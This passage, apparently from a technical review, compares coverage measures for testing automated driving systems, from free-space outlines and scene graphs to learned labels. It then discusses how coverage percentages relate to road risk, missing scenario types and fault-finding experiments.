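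In an invented example, a car at 54 km/h covers 30 metres in two seconds. Five lines fan out from its bonnet, each up to 30 metres long, and their lengths, rounded to steps of 5 metres, form the outline. On an empty road the outline is 30, 30, 30, 30, 30. A lorry 20 metres ahead shortens the middle line and gives 30, 30, 20, 30, 30. Each line has six possible lengths, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible outlines. With steps of one metre there would be 30⁵, or about 24 million. *PhysCov* lets the user adjust this approximation, trading quality for less computation. A coarse outline is quick to calculate but merges scenes that may call for different driving, while a very fine one makes almost every moment count as different.

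Hildebrandt and colleagues applied the measure to two simulated systems and to recordings from a real one. They found a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes the tests exposed. Larger test suites tend to produce more outlines and more crashes, so the correlation is most informative about the measure when the suites compared are the same size.

The outline records an object's position but not its type. A pedestrian at the kerb and a post in the same place remove the same part of the reachable area, even though the pedestrian might step into the road. The outline also leaves out the colour of traffic lights.

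The assumption that objects outside the reachable area matter less works well for a car at speed, but it can fail for a car that has stopped part-way through a left turn, because the stopped car can reach very little. Accelerating at 3 m/s², it would travel 6 metres in the next two seconds, while an oncoming car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres. The oncoming car could therefore be well outside the outline and two seconds from a collision, and the dangerous left turn would then fill the same cell as the harmless one. Looking further ahead would help, but it would enlarge the area and increase the number of possible outlines.

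### Scenes as graphs

A scene graph records what the objects are. Each road user or piece of road is a node, and a line between two nodes shows their relationship, such as "in this lane" or "ahead of". In *S3C*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) reduce sensor inputs to such graphs and use each distinct graph as a coverage cell. Two camera images with different trees, buildings and paintwork can give the same graph, in which case they count as the same scene. A dangerous left turn can give a different graph from a harmless one, because when the ego vehicle stops in the dangerous turn, an oncoming car is still in front of it.

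In simulation with a camera-based vehicle, S3C separated the kinds of input that caused failures better than existing techniques did. This is direct evidence on the uniformity hypothesis, since a cell is useful only if the vehicle tends to get the same result, pass or fail, throughout it. The researchers also tried S3C on open datasets of real driving and found both promise and shortcomings. One general difficulty, as with rule-based tags, is that software may miss objects in real images.

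The engineer again decides how alike two scenes must be to count as the same. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, by Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, describes a later tool that builds scene graphs for the CARLA simulator and lets the user adjust their precision. If the graph records only "car ahead", a scene with a car 5 metres away counts as the same as one with a car 50 metres away. Adding distance bands separates them and increases the number of cells. S3C also treats each scene by itself. *STADA* (2026) extends the approach to specifications that describe how a scene should develop over time, and generates tests to cover them.

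*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) gives a full method for building and comparing graphs. It starts with a map that records which lanes follow on from one another, which run side by side and which run in opposite directions. For every pair of road users, the program then traces a path along the lanes between them. If the path only continues forward, one road user is following the other. One sideways step to a parallel lane makes them neighbours, and one step to an oncoming lane makes them opposite. The program ignores pairs that are too far apart. For opposite traffic, the limit is 100 metres ahead but only 10 metres behind, because a car that has already passed matters less.

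This produces too many links, so the program adds following links first, then neighbour links, then opposite links, taking the shortest first within each type. It skips a link if a short chain of existing links already connects the two road users. In a queue of three cars, for example, the third follows the second and the second follows the first, so the program doesn't link the third to the first.

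The researchers then drew 18 small graphs by hand, which they call archetypes. The simplest has two vehicles, one following the other, and the largest has five. A standard algorithm checks whether the graph of a scene contains an archetype. Two scenes count as the same for this purpose if they contain the same archetype, whatever else is in them.

The comparison covered 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA and 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from six American cities. One vehicle following another, with the pair otherwise isolated, appeared in 42.3 per cent of the CARLA scenes and 31.8 per cent of the real ones. The harder patterns were much rarer in simulation. Traffic from the opposite direction at a junction appeared in 2.6 per cent of CARLA scenes and 9.1 per cent of real ones. A "cut-out" at a junction, where a vehicle leaves the lane and reveals another in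 front of it, appeared in 0.3 per cent of CARLA scenes and 8.2 per cent of real ones.

Checking only whether each archetype appears would hide this gap, because 0.3 per cent of 2,050 scenes is still about six scenes. Mühlenstädt and Bause also check for speeds that are underrepresented within each archetype. They count a gap wherever a speed range holds at least 0.5 per cent of the real examples but CARLA's share is less than 15 per cent of the real share. When a vehicle had one car ahead and another alongside, the simulated car alongside was rarely travelling at 12 to 15 m/s (43 to 54 km/h), though real ones often were. The paper lists further gaps for pairs of patterns, such as following together with overtaking, but overtaking is not among its 18 archetypes, so those figures are hard to interpret.

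The overall result was 62 per cent "node coverage". A node in these graphs is a road user, so the figure appears to be the share of road users who belong to at least one archetype. If so, it measures how much of the traffic the list of archetypes describes, whereas coverage usually measures how much of a list the tests have exercised. This makes it a useful check on the list itself, because 38 per cent of road users were doing something that no archetype captured. None of the 18 archetypes is specifically about a pedestrian, and there is no relationship for crossing traffic. Under the path rule, a car approaching on a side road from the left can count as "opposite", like an oncoming car, because it is alongside the lane that the ego vehicle would enter by turning left.

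To avoid hand-drawn patterns, the researchers also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes end up close together. The training used no labelled examples. Instead, the program made two altered copies of every graph by adding small random errors to speeds and distances and deleting about one link in ten, and the network learned to place the two copies near each other and away from other scenes. Coverage then depends on whether simulated scenes exist in every region where real scenes are dense.

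The training therefore determines what counts as similar. Deleting a link at random teaches the network to treat a scene as much the same when one relationship is missing. That is usually right, but it can be wrong if the missing link is the one to an oncoming car. The researchers checked the result by comparing randomly chosen scenes with their nearest neighbours, but did not test whether the ADS tends to pass or fail alike on scenes that the network places close together. Someone also has to choose how close two scenes must be to count as similar.

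### Changes of plan

The measures so far describe traffic as an outside observer would see it. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) examine what the ADS planned to do and what made it change its plan. They test several automated vehicles together because a scripted car does not react as another automated vehicle would. In their opening example, an automated vehicle avoids a scripted car, but two automated vehicles given the same starting points and destinations collide.

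An ADS plans a few seconds of movement at a time and keeps revising the plan. The researchers record an interaction when a vehicle's plan changes markedly and something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light, probably caused the change. One planner they use, FrenetiX, recalculates its route every tenth of a second. They compare each FrenetiX plan with the previous one by adding up the distances between the positions predicted for the same moments. If the total exceeds a threshold, they count this as a marked change. Apollo's planning software sends a message that gives the reason for a new plan, so they can identify the cause more directly.

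The cell depends on how far the end of the plan moved. Braking moves the end backwards, and changing lane moves it sideways. The researchers divide each direction into ten bands plus one for extreme values, which gives a map of 11 × 11 = 121 cells. The middle cell means no change.

Their program, EVITA, searches for scenarios with many interactions of varied kinds and as few vehicles as possible. They compared it with DoppelTest, an earlier program that searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. EVITA filled more of the map and found more kinds of collision than DoppelTest on all five suburban and motorway layouts tested with FrenetiX, over ten repetitions. The researchers conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions.

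Their results with Apollo, on a street with two junctions in Sunnyvale, California, fit that conclusion less well. The two programs produced similar numbers of interactions, and DoppelTest covered slightly more types, but EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds while DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. Something other than the number of filled cells must explain why EVITA found more collisions, perhaps the way it favours scenarios with fewer vehicles.

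The map records the size and direction of a reaction but not its cause. Braking for a red light and braking equally hard for a pedestrian fill the same cell, as do the two left turns if the vehicle stops equally sharply in both. More seriously, an ADS that fails to detect a pedestrian will not replan in response, so the map records nothing of the encounter. A separate collision check would detect a crash, but if the pedestrian jumped clear, neither the coverage score nor the collision count would show it. The map can also contain false entries, since a plan may change for some other reason while a car is nearby. The researchers inspected a sample and judged this effect negligible.

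### Labels from a learned model

Fleets produce far more recordings than people can watch, so *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to tag them. Several of the researchers work at Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, which supplied 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each. The cells come from a large American study of human drivers, which sorted conflicts into types such as turning across another vehicle's path. The paper uses the types that involve other road users and gives their number as 68, although the relevant rows of its own table add up to 75.

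The researchers trained SCOUT, a small model, in two stages. They first used most of 10,000 labelled scenes to adapt Gemma 3, a general model that handles images and text, to answer yes or no for each type of conflict. The adapted model then labelled the other 80,000 scenes. In the second stage, SCOUT learned to reproduce those labels from the internal numbers that the vehicle's perception software had already calculated, without using the images.

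A person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, the large model takes 69 seconds, and SCOUT takes about 7 seconds. Labelling 90,000 scenes would take people at least 15,000 hours, the large model about 1,700 hours, and SCOUT about 180 hours.

On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT's average F1 score was 0.80, against 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines precision, the share of reported conflicts that are real, with recall, the share of real conflicts that are reported, and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT did worst on turning conflicts, the group that includes the left turn, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.72. For every 100 real turning conflicts, it would miss 28 and report about 19 false ones. The reference labels came from a mostly automated program, although the paper treats them as human. The scores therefore show agreement with that program more than with a person's judgement, and the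 true error may be different.

Errors of this size matter little for common conflicts but can distort the coverage of rare ones. If a fleet has recorded 500 rear-end conflicts, that cell will be filled despite the ones the model misses. But suppose a type of conflict never occurs in 10,000 scenes and the model wrongly reports it once in every thousand. Its cell then receives ten tags and looks well covered when it should be empty. If a type occurs only once, the model will often miss it and leave its cell empty. It would be sensible for a person to check one scene from each cell before accepting it as filled, which would take between 11 and 17 hours for 68 cells.

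SCOUT is also limited by the perception software. If that software failed to detect a cyclist, SCOUT's input may contain little trace of the cyclist, so the same failure that made the conflict dangerous may also leave it unlabelled.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What a cell is | Total number of cells | Data needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre sequences | An ordered series of manoeuvres | Known for a given list and length | Recorded movement | Other road users, unless the list includes their actions |
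| PhysCov | An outline of the free space within reach | Finite, but includes impossible outlines | Vehicle's speed and direction, sensor readings | What an object is; fast traffic outside the outline |
| S3C | A scene graph | Depends on the specification and level of detail | Objects and their relationships | The order of events |
| Archetypes | A hand-drawn traffic pattern | 18 | Positions and a lane map | Patterns that nobody drew |
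| Learned similarity | A region of similar scenes | Open-ended | Positions, a lane map and a reference collection | Differences that training teaches the network to ignore |
| Interaction map | The size and direction of a change of plan | 121 | Successive plans from the ADS | Causes; hazards that the ADS did not react to |
| SCOUT | A type of conflict | 68 as reported | Perception data and labelled scenes | Types not on the list; objects that perception missed |

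When the total number of cells is known, it depends on how finely the engineer divides the grid. Using twenty bands instead of ten would give the interaction map 441 cells instead of 121. When the total is open-ended, a tester can still plot how many new cells each extra hour of testing adds, or compare the tests with a reference collection, as Mühlenstädt and Bause do. They found specific gaps this way without listing every possible scene, but the method cannot reveal a gap that the reference collection shares.

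An approval agency could count manoeuvre sequences or archetypes without the developer's help, because it would need only positions, which a simulator can supply. It would need data from the developer to calculate interaction maps, which require the plans that the ADS made and discarded, or SCOUT, which requires the internal output of the ADS's perception software. A software update can change what that output means, and the developer would then have to retrain SCOUT. A rise in coverage after the update might therefore come from the new labels rather than new driving.

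## What a coverage percentage implies about risk on the road

Someone deciding whether to let a driverless car onto public roads needs to know how often it is likely to hurt people. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough* expresses this residual risk as, for example, the probability of a fatality or serious injury per hour of driving. The measures described so far count what a test suite has exercised, and nobody can convert them into such a probability without knowing more about the traffic and the vehicle.

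### Exposure, failure and severity

The risk from one behaviour depends on three quantities. Exposure is how often the vehicle meets the behaviour, per mile or per hour. The probability of failure is the share of those encounters that the ADS handles unacceptably, and severity is the average harm when it does. The total is

risk = sum over all behaviours of (exposure × probability of failure × severity)

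The coverage ratio is the number of cells exercised divided by the number defined, so it includes none of the three. A cell counts the same whether the vehicle will encounter its conditions every day or once in ten years.

Suppose a suite covers 95 of 100 cells, and the ADS would fail 1 time in 50 in each of the five missing cells.

| How often the vehicle meets each missing cell | Coverage | Failures from the five missing cells |
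|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 miles | 95% | 5 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 = one per 100,000 miles |
| Once per million miles | 95% | 5 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/50 = one per 10 million miles |

The failure rates differ by a factor of 100, but the vehicle that fails less often may be more dangerous if its failures are more severe. For example, the failures in the first row could be scraped bumpers and those in the second could be collisions with pedestrians.

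The 95 covered cells also carry risk, possibly most of it. If the vehicle encounters a particular covered cell every 10 miles and fails once in 10,000 encounters, that cell alone accounts for one failure per 100,000 miles, as many as all five missing cells in the first row combined. A single test run of that cell would almost certainly pass. Weighting each cell by its frequency in real traffic accounts for exposure, but the score still omits the other two quantities.

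Engineers can estimate the missing quantities, with some error. In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (2023), de Gelder and Op den Camp estimate exposure from recorded driving and the probability of a crash from simulation, then multiply the two for each category of scenario. They also calculate how uncertain the product is. If a type of scenario occurs 4 times in 100 hours of recordings, and the occurrences are independent, the exposure is 0.04 per hour with a standard error of √4 ÷ 100 = 0.02, half the estimate. For the crash probability, they repeatedly resample the recorded scenarios and measure how much the estimate varies, then add the error from running a limited number of simulations.

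With enough data, this method could support a claim such as "95 per cent certain that the fatality rate is below one per 10 million hours". De Gelder and Op den Camp demonstrate it in three types of scenario, on a controller that manages only speed and following distance. They say a reliable estimate would need much more data than they used. Their calculation accounts for variation within the known categories, but does not address whether the list of categories is complete.

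### What one pass per cell shows

A tester who runs each cell once and counts a pass as evidence about the whole cell is relying on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the ADS either passes every test in a cell or fails every one. If the hypothesis holds exactly, one run is enough, because it shows whether the probability of failure in the cell is 0 or 1. Otherwise, one pass shows little more than that the ADS doesn't always fail there.

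Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the vehicle as well as on the grid. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that changes lane into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. A later version of the software keeps a larger distance and never changes lane in the same test, so the test hardly exercises the manoeuvre that revealed the earlier fault. A cell in which results were alike before a software update may therefore give mixed results after it.

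Without the hypothesis, the tester has to rely on statistics. Suppose the ADS fails in a share p of the encounters that belong to a cell, and the tester draws n of those encounters at random. The chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n once n is more than about 20

| Runs, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
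|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The table shows only which failure rates the passes can rule out, so the true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. A hundred passes don't rule out the failure rate of 1 in 50 used in the earlier example, because an ADS with that rate would still pass all 100 runs 13 per cent of the time. Single passes in many cells don't help much either. If the ADS failed 1 time in 50 in each of the 95 covered cells, a suite with one run per cell would still produce 95 passes about 15 per cent of the time.

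The bound also requires the runs to be independent and to include encounters in the proportions in which they occur on the road. Repeating an identical simulation 100 times doesn't count as 100 runs. A suite built for coverage deliberately gives a rare cell as many runs as a common one. That is sensible for finding faults, but it means the share of runs that pass doesn't estimate how often the vehicle would pass on the road.

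Testers can correct for this if they know how far the suite differs from real traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp run extra simulations of the most dangerous encounters, then weight each result by how common the encounter is on the road relative to the simulations. Suppose a very short gap occurs in 1 per cent of real left turns but in 50 per cent of the test runs. Each failure at a short gap then counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 1/50 of a failure. The 1 per cent figure has to come from road data, and any error in it makes the correction less accurate.

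For a whole vehicle, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says critical systems need a failure rate of around one per 100 million hours of operation. By the same rule, showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving 10 hours a day would need more than eight years, with no changes to its software. Testers therefore look for reasons to treat one test result as evidence about many untested cases, and how much a coverage percentage shows depends largely on how good those reasons are.

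### Whether autopilots are consistent enough

Li and colleagues, including Sifakis, argued in 2025 that testers of automated vehicles have taken two such reasons from conventional engineering without checking that they apply. The first is rationality, which here means only that an ADS that passes a hard test will also pass every easier version of it. The second is determinacy, which means that if an ADS completes a manoeuvre safely from some starting state, it should also do so when a test begins from any state it passed through on the way. An ADS can choose between manoeuvres and still be determinate, as long as it carries out the chosen one consistently.

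To check for rationality, they define one test as harder than another if every safe way of driving through the first would also be safe in the second. In their scenarios, the ego vehicle has to cross or join a road where another car has priority, and a third car is stopped just beyond that point on the ego vehicle's route. Moving either car further away makes the test easier because it gives the ego vehicle more options.

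They then worked out the hardest test in which the ego vehicle can still go first. The approaching car drives at the speed limit and starts at a distance equal to that speed multiplied by the time the ego vehicle needs to accelerate to the crossing point. The stationary car is beyond that point by the distance the ego vehicle needs to brake to a stop. A rational ADS that passes this test should pass with any larger distances, and a few runs near the limit would cover the whole range.

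They applied the method to eight open autopilots. Four of them (Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots associated with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL) have separate modules for perception, planning and control. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end AI systems, in which a trained model does most of the processing that turns sensor readings into driving commands.

Five of the eight systems were not rational. Apollo and all four end-to-end systems passed some tests but failed easier ones. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of tests for the affected scenario types. Those shares are small, but a tester who assumes that a system that passes hard tests will also pass easier ones would skip the tests that reveal these failures.

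None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL's was determinate when braking. In one run, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 m/s, 11 metres before the crossing point, with the other car 27.6 metres away. It accelerated and crossed safely. After the first 2.7 metres of that run, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When a new test started from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the other car.

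The braking results were similar. Apollo could brake safely from 30 m/s, but it needed 26 metres more to stop when a test began at 27.5 m/s than when it slowed through that speed after starting at 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. Part of the difference may be that a car slowing from 30 m/s already has its brakes on when it reaches 27.5 m/s, while a car that starts at 27.5 m/s still has to apply them. At that speed, it travels nearly 14 metres in half a second. Even so, a grid that records only speed and distance puts both situations in the same cell, and a pass in one would be poor evidence about the other.

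Some of the inconsistencies involve differences that hardly any grid would include. LMDrive joined a road ahead of a car 35 metres away, but when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, it waited for both. The group's earlier paper, by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reported detailed results for the four modular autopilots:

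| Scenario | Tests | Tests with a defect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| Changing lane | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| All | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% |

The defects include collisions, broken traffic rules, software failures and cars that got stuck. The researchers concentrated the tests around the point where an autopilot switches from waiting to going, because they expected mistakes there, so the results don't mean that these autopilots would fail in 27 per cent of encounters on the road. For the risk sum, the results give evidence about the probability of failure in one kind of difficult encounter, but not about exposure to it.

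A test result with no defects can also mislead. Autoware showed no defects in 381 lane-change tests because it drove cautiously and never changed lane. A tester who marked "lane change" as covered because the script called for one, and passed every run without a collision, would have recorded full coverage and a perfect score.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to commercial robotaxis. The researchers didn't test any industrial autopilots, and they acknowledge that these may be built far more carefully than open ones. Their results do show that developers should test for consistency rather than assume it. The researchers also think engineers can design for consistency. For example, an autopilot that always brakes at the same rate b is determinate, because its speed after a further distance x depends only on its current speed v (the square of the new speed is v² − 2bx). But they find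 it hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end AI system.

### Cutting speed and distance into intervals

Testers who divide a range of speeds or distances into intervals usually test one value in each, which applies the uniformity hypothesis to numbers. This is reasonable when increasing the value moves the result in only one direction. If a car stops in time from 50 km/h, it should also stop in time from 45 or 40, provided that its braking distance never rises as its speed falls. The tester should then pick the highest speed in the interval.

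Crossing ahead of another car is less simple, because a car that starts slowly takes longer to clear the crossing point, while one that starts fast needs more room to stop beyond it. Li and colleagues therefore use both ends of the interval, requiring the approaching car to be far enough away for the slowest start and the stationary car to be far enough away for the fastest. Some tests the autopilot could pass lie outside these limits and remain uncovered. Narrower intervals shrink that uncovered region, so for a rational and determinate autopilot, the researchers can calculate how much of the range a given set of tests covers.

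In one case from the 2024 results, Apollo switches several times between waiting and going first as the approaching car's starting distance increases. Apollo approached a merge at 15 m/s, with a stationary car 100 metres beyond it. It waited when the approaching car started 65 metres from the merge, went first at 70 to 85 metres, waited at 90 to 155 metres, and went first at 160 metres or more. If the tester uses a band from 50 to 100 metres, a single run at 75 metres shows Apollo going first, but a single run at 95 metres would probably show it waiting.

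Li and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the other car, which was reacting to Apollo. When the other car had enough distance, it moved over within its lane and drove past. When it was closer, it didn't have time to move over, so it stopped and let Apollo go. All these runs were safe, but they show that the outcome of an interaction can switch back and forth across a wide range of values, so one value cannot represent the whole range.

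A coverage percentage may not show how wide an interval each tested value represents. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, imagine two suppliers who both claim complete or nearly complete coverage of the same ODD, although one tested much more finely than the other. The paper proposes reporting two figures to distinguish them. The first is coverage weighted by probability, in which each tested value counts for the share of real traffic in its interval. The second is the variance within the intervals, which measures how far real values typically lie from the tested value.

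Suppose oncoming cars are equally likely to have any speed between 30 and 50 km/h. One test at 40 km/h covers the whole range, and so do four tests at 32.5, 37.5, 42.5 and 47.5 km/h, so both suites score 100 per cent on the first figure. A real car's speed typically differs from the nearest tested speed by 5.8 km/h with one test (the square root of the variance) and by 1.4 km/h with four. Weissensteiner and Stettinger use a clustering method to concentrate tests around the values most common in real traffic, so fewer tests are needed for a given variance.

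Their second figure shows how finely the tester has sampled the traffic. They concede that variance is a weak measure of risk. The variance doesn't depend on how the ADS behaves. Four closely spaced speeds could all miss a fault that appears only between 44 and 46 km/h, while a single test might be enough for an ADS whose behaviour changes smoothly.

They also suggest a threshold for the first figure, such as 99.73 per cent, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean. A fleet that makes a million left turns a year would still make 2,700 turns outside that range. If the omitted values are the extremes, such as the fastest oncoming cars and the shortest gaps, those turns could account for far more than 0.27 per cent of the failures.

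### Behaviours nobody listed

So far the sum includes only known behaviours. A behaviour missing from the list adds to the risk on the road but is left out of the calculation. Nobody can test for it directly, but recordings of real traffic can show how much is likely to be missing.

Hauer and colleagues check whether a list of scenario types is complete by comparing the problem to collecting football stickers. A collector who buys stickers at random gets the common ones quickly and waits a long time for the rarest. Each encounter in a recording is like a sticker, and its type is a kind of scenario, such as a cut-in. The researchers add one imaginary type to the known list, give it a probability, and scale down the other probabilities to make room. They then simulate many collectors to find how many encounters are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing every type at least once. If the real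 recordings contain more encounters than that and no new type has appeared, they conclude that the list isn't missing any type as common as the imaginary one.

| Probability of the imaginary type | Motorway, 15 known types | Motorway, 45 known types | City, 30 known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 46,007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 47,876 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,600 |

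Most of these numbers are close to the 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 that the 3/n rule gives, because the simulated collector mostly waits for the single rarest type, and seeing no new type in n encounters is like seeing no failure in n runs. The number of known types hardly matters. The first two city figures are higher because the city list already includes types as rare as 1 in 10,000, which the collector must also find. About 3,000 encounters would be enough in the city too if the aim were only to rule out an unknown type with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

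The researchers work through an example with 50,000 recorded motorway encounters. Their method requires 46,561 encounters for a 99 per cent chance of recording a type that occurs once in 10,000, so they stop collecting. They describe the result as a 99 per cent probability that no unrecorded type this common exists. Strictly, it means that if such a type existed, the recordings would have had at least a 99 per cent chance of including it.

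These figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about real roads, because Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions. The fourth came from American driving data that researchers had sorted into six predefined types, so it could not include a seventh.

The guarantee also applies to each missing type separately. A thousand unlisted types, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, would all be too rare to count in the worked case, but together they would make up 1 in every 100 encounters. In practice, the engineers would notice that new types kept turning up, and the Good-Turing estimate uses this information.

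### Estimating the total that is missing

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*

 is the title of a 2024 paper on this kind of estimate, and it describes the idea well. Simple frequencies leave no room for anything new. If 10,000 recorded left turns fall into 40 types, the shares of those types add up to 100 per cent, as though a forty-first were impossible. The mathematicians Good and Turing found a better rule, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to their wartime work on the Enigma cipher:

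chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters

This works because an encounter that is the only example of its type in the recordings would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such encounters therefore estimates how often a further encounter will be of a new type.

The exact version applies to independent draws, and *Forking* (2026) sets it out for language models. After n draws, the expected chance that the next one is a new type is the sum of p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ over all types, where p_y is the probability of type y. This equals the expected number of types seen exactly once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1.

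Suppose 12 of the 40 types of left turn appear only once. The estimate is 12 ÷ 10,000, so about 1 left turn in 830 would be of a type that nobody has listed. This figure is rough because it is based on only 12 types, but it provides the exposure missing from the risk sum. If the ADS failed in 1 of every 50 left turns of unlisted types, there would be one such failure in about 42,000 left turns overall. Neither that failure rate nor the severity of the failures can be estimated from the recordings, because nobody has seen these types of left turn.

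A type of behaviour seen once or twice is hardly better known than one never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to the total probability of conditions with fewer examples than a minimum the user sets. For a test suite, that minimum could be the number of examples an engineer needs before trusting a simulation of the behaviour.

Driving data often break the assumption of independence. A car that passes the same roadworks 30 times in a week records 30 encounters of one type, although they amount to little more than one observation. The type no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate is too low. An engineer can reduce the problem by counting the types that appear on only one trip and dividing by the number of trips, which estimates how many new types the next trip will bring. Some error may remain even with plentiful data. In the language experiments in *Forking*,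 an estimator built on the same idea was 6 to 14 per cent below the measured share of new continuations.

### Checking the list against the recordings

Both methods need someone to notice that an encounter doesn't fit any existing type. De Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO address this by separating two kinds of coverage: whether the collected scenarios include everything relevant in the ODD, and whether they account for everything in the recordings.

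For the first kind, they use the category-attribute pairs described earlier, where each attribute is a tag and n is the number of examples required:

tag coverage = sum over all tag-category pairs of min(n, number of examples) ÷ (n × number of pairs)

For the second kind, they calculate the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, and the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in one. Another version checks whether each vehicle belongs to a scenario for the whole time it is nearby.

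Their German motorway recordings are drone videos of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places. The researchers treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Pairing each category with each of 18 tags gave 180 pairs. In the rarest pair, the ego vehicle changed lane with a vehicle behind it while another vehicle moved to the right. This pair had 12 examples, so coverage was still full when every pair needed ten.

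Yet the ten categories accounted for only about 75 per cent of the moments in the same recordings. In the rest, either no vehicle was doing anything on the list or no other vehicle was present. A Good-Turing count of the 180 pairs would not have revealed this gap either, because no pair appeared exactly once and the estimate of what was missing would therefore have been zero.

Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the coverage from 75 per cent to 100. That may be sensible, but the researchers point out that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would have the same effect and add almost no information.

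The count of vehicles was more useful for finding particular gaps. Every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane played a main part in at least one scenario. At 15 metres, some vehicles did not. They were in front of the one the ego vehicle was following, mostly in traffic jams. Coverage fell further for vehicles in other lanes and behind. An engineer can look at such vehicles and decide whether they matter. The second vehicle ahead probably does, because if it brakes hard, the vehicle in between may have to as well.

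Neither kind of coverage can show what is missing from the recordings. If the camera never recorded a vehicle's path, that vehicle is absent from both the numerator and the denominator. De Gelder and colleagues call this a problem of completeness and leave measuring it to future work.

### When the traffic or the place changes

All these estimates apply only to the kind of traffic that produced the data. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. After a million encounters on the plains, the sticker method would indicate a nearly complete list and the Good-Turing estimate would be close to zero. Both results could be correct for the plains, but neither would show that mountain scenarios were missing.

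Moving to a new area can also change how common the known behaviours are. In the example at the start of the section, suppose the vehicle meets each of the five missing cells once per million miles in the suburbs and once per 10,000 miles in a city centre. Moving the service into the city would multiply the failures from those cells by 100, but coverage would stay at 95 per cent. The 3/n bound would not carry over to the city either, because a hundred passes drawn from suburban left turns limit the failure rate only for suburban left turns, and the city may have more of the turns that the ADS handles badly.

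Traffic can change even if the vehicle stays in the same area. Weissensteiner and Stettinger expect that the distributions of speeds and gaps may shift as automated vehicles become more common, because they don't drive as people do. Recordings made before a large robotaxi fleet arrived would then be out of date, partly because the fleet itself had changed the traffic.

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares how often features such as weather, road type and time of day occur in a scenario suite and in the target operational domain, the place where the vehicle will drive. The true frequencies in the target domain are unknown, so the method infers them from limited data under a range of starting assumptions and gives an interval instead of a single score. The interval should be wide when there is little data from a new city.

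A developer with recordings from two cities can run a more direct check. The developer calculates the Good-Turing estimate from the first city's data alone, then counts what fraction of encounters in the second city are of a type not seen in the first. If the estimate was 1 in 800 but 1 in 50 encounters in the second city is of a new type, the first city's data were a poor guide to the second and may be just as poor a guide to a third.

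## Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more faults

A coverage score gives little information about how often a vehicle will fail on the road, but it could still help testers if suites with higher coverage expose more faults. Researchers usually check this by deliberately putting defects, called seeded faults, into a driving program and seeing which suites find them. They also need a random suite for comparison, because almost any large collection of tests will find some faults.

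### Coverage-guided tests against random ones

Hawkins and Alexander ran the experiment proposed in the 2015 York report. They used MASON, a Java library for simulating many moving agents, to build a small traffic world with straight roads, T-junctions, dead ends, and parked and moving cars. The ego vehicle had to find its way to a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or needlessly crossing the centre line.

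The researchers seeded 20 faults and used seven of them in the comparison. Two of the seven slightly misplaced the points that the car steers towards, and three weakened its view of the road markings. The other two affected only overtaking. One of these made the car look for obstacles in the direction it was already heading instead of the direction it was about to take.

Hawkins and Alexander based their 216-cell grid, described earlier, on three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. The guided method generated 20,000 maps but simulated only those that fell into an empty cell. Given the same computing time, the random method simulated every map it generated. The researchers ran each map seven times, once with each fault, and repeated the whole comparison five times.

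| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated, on average | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
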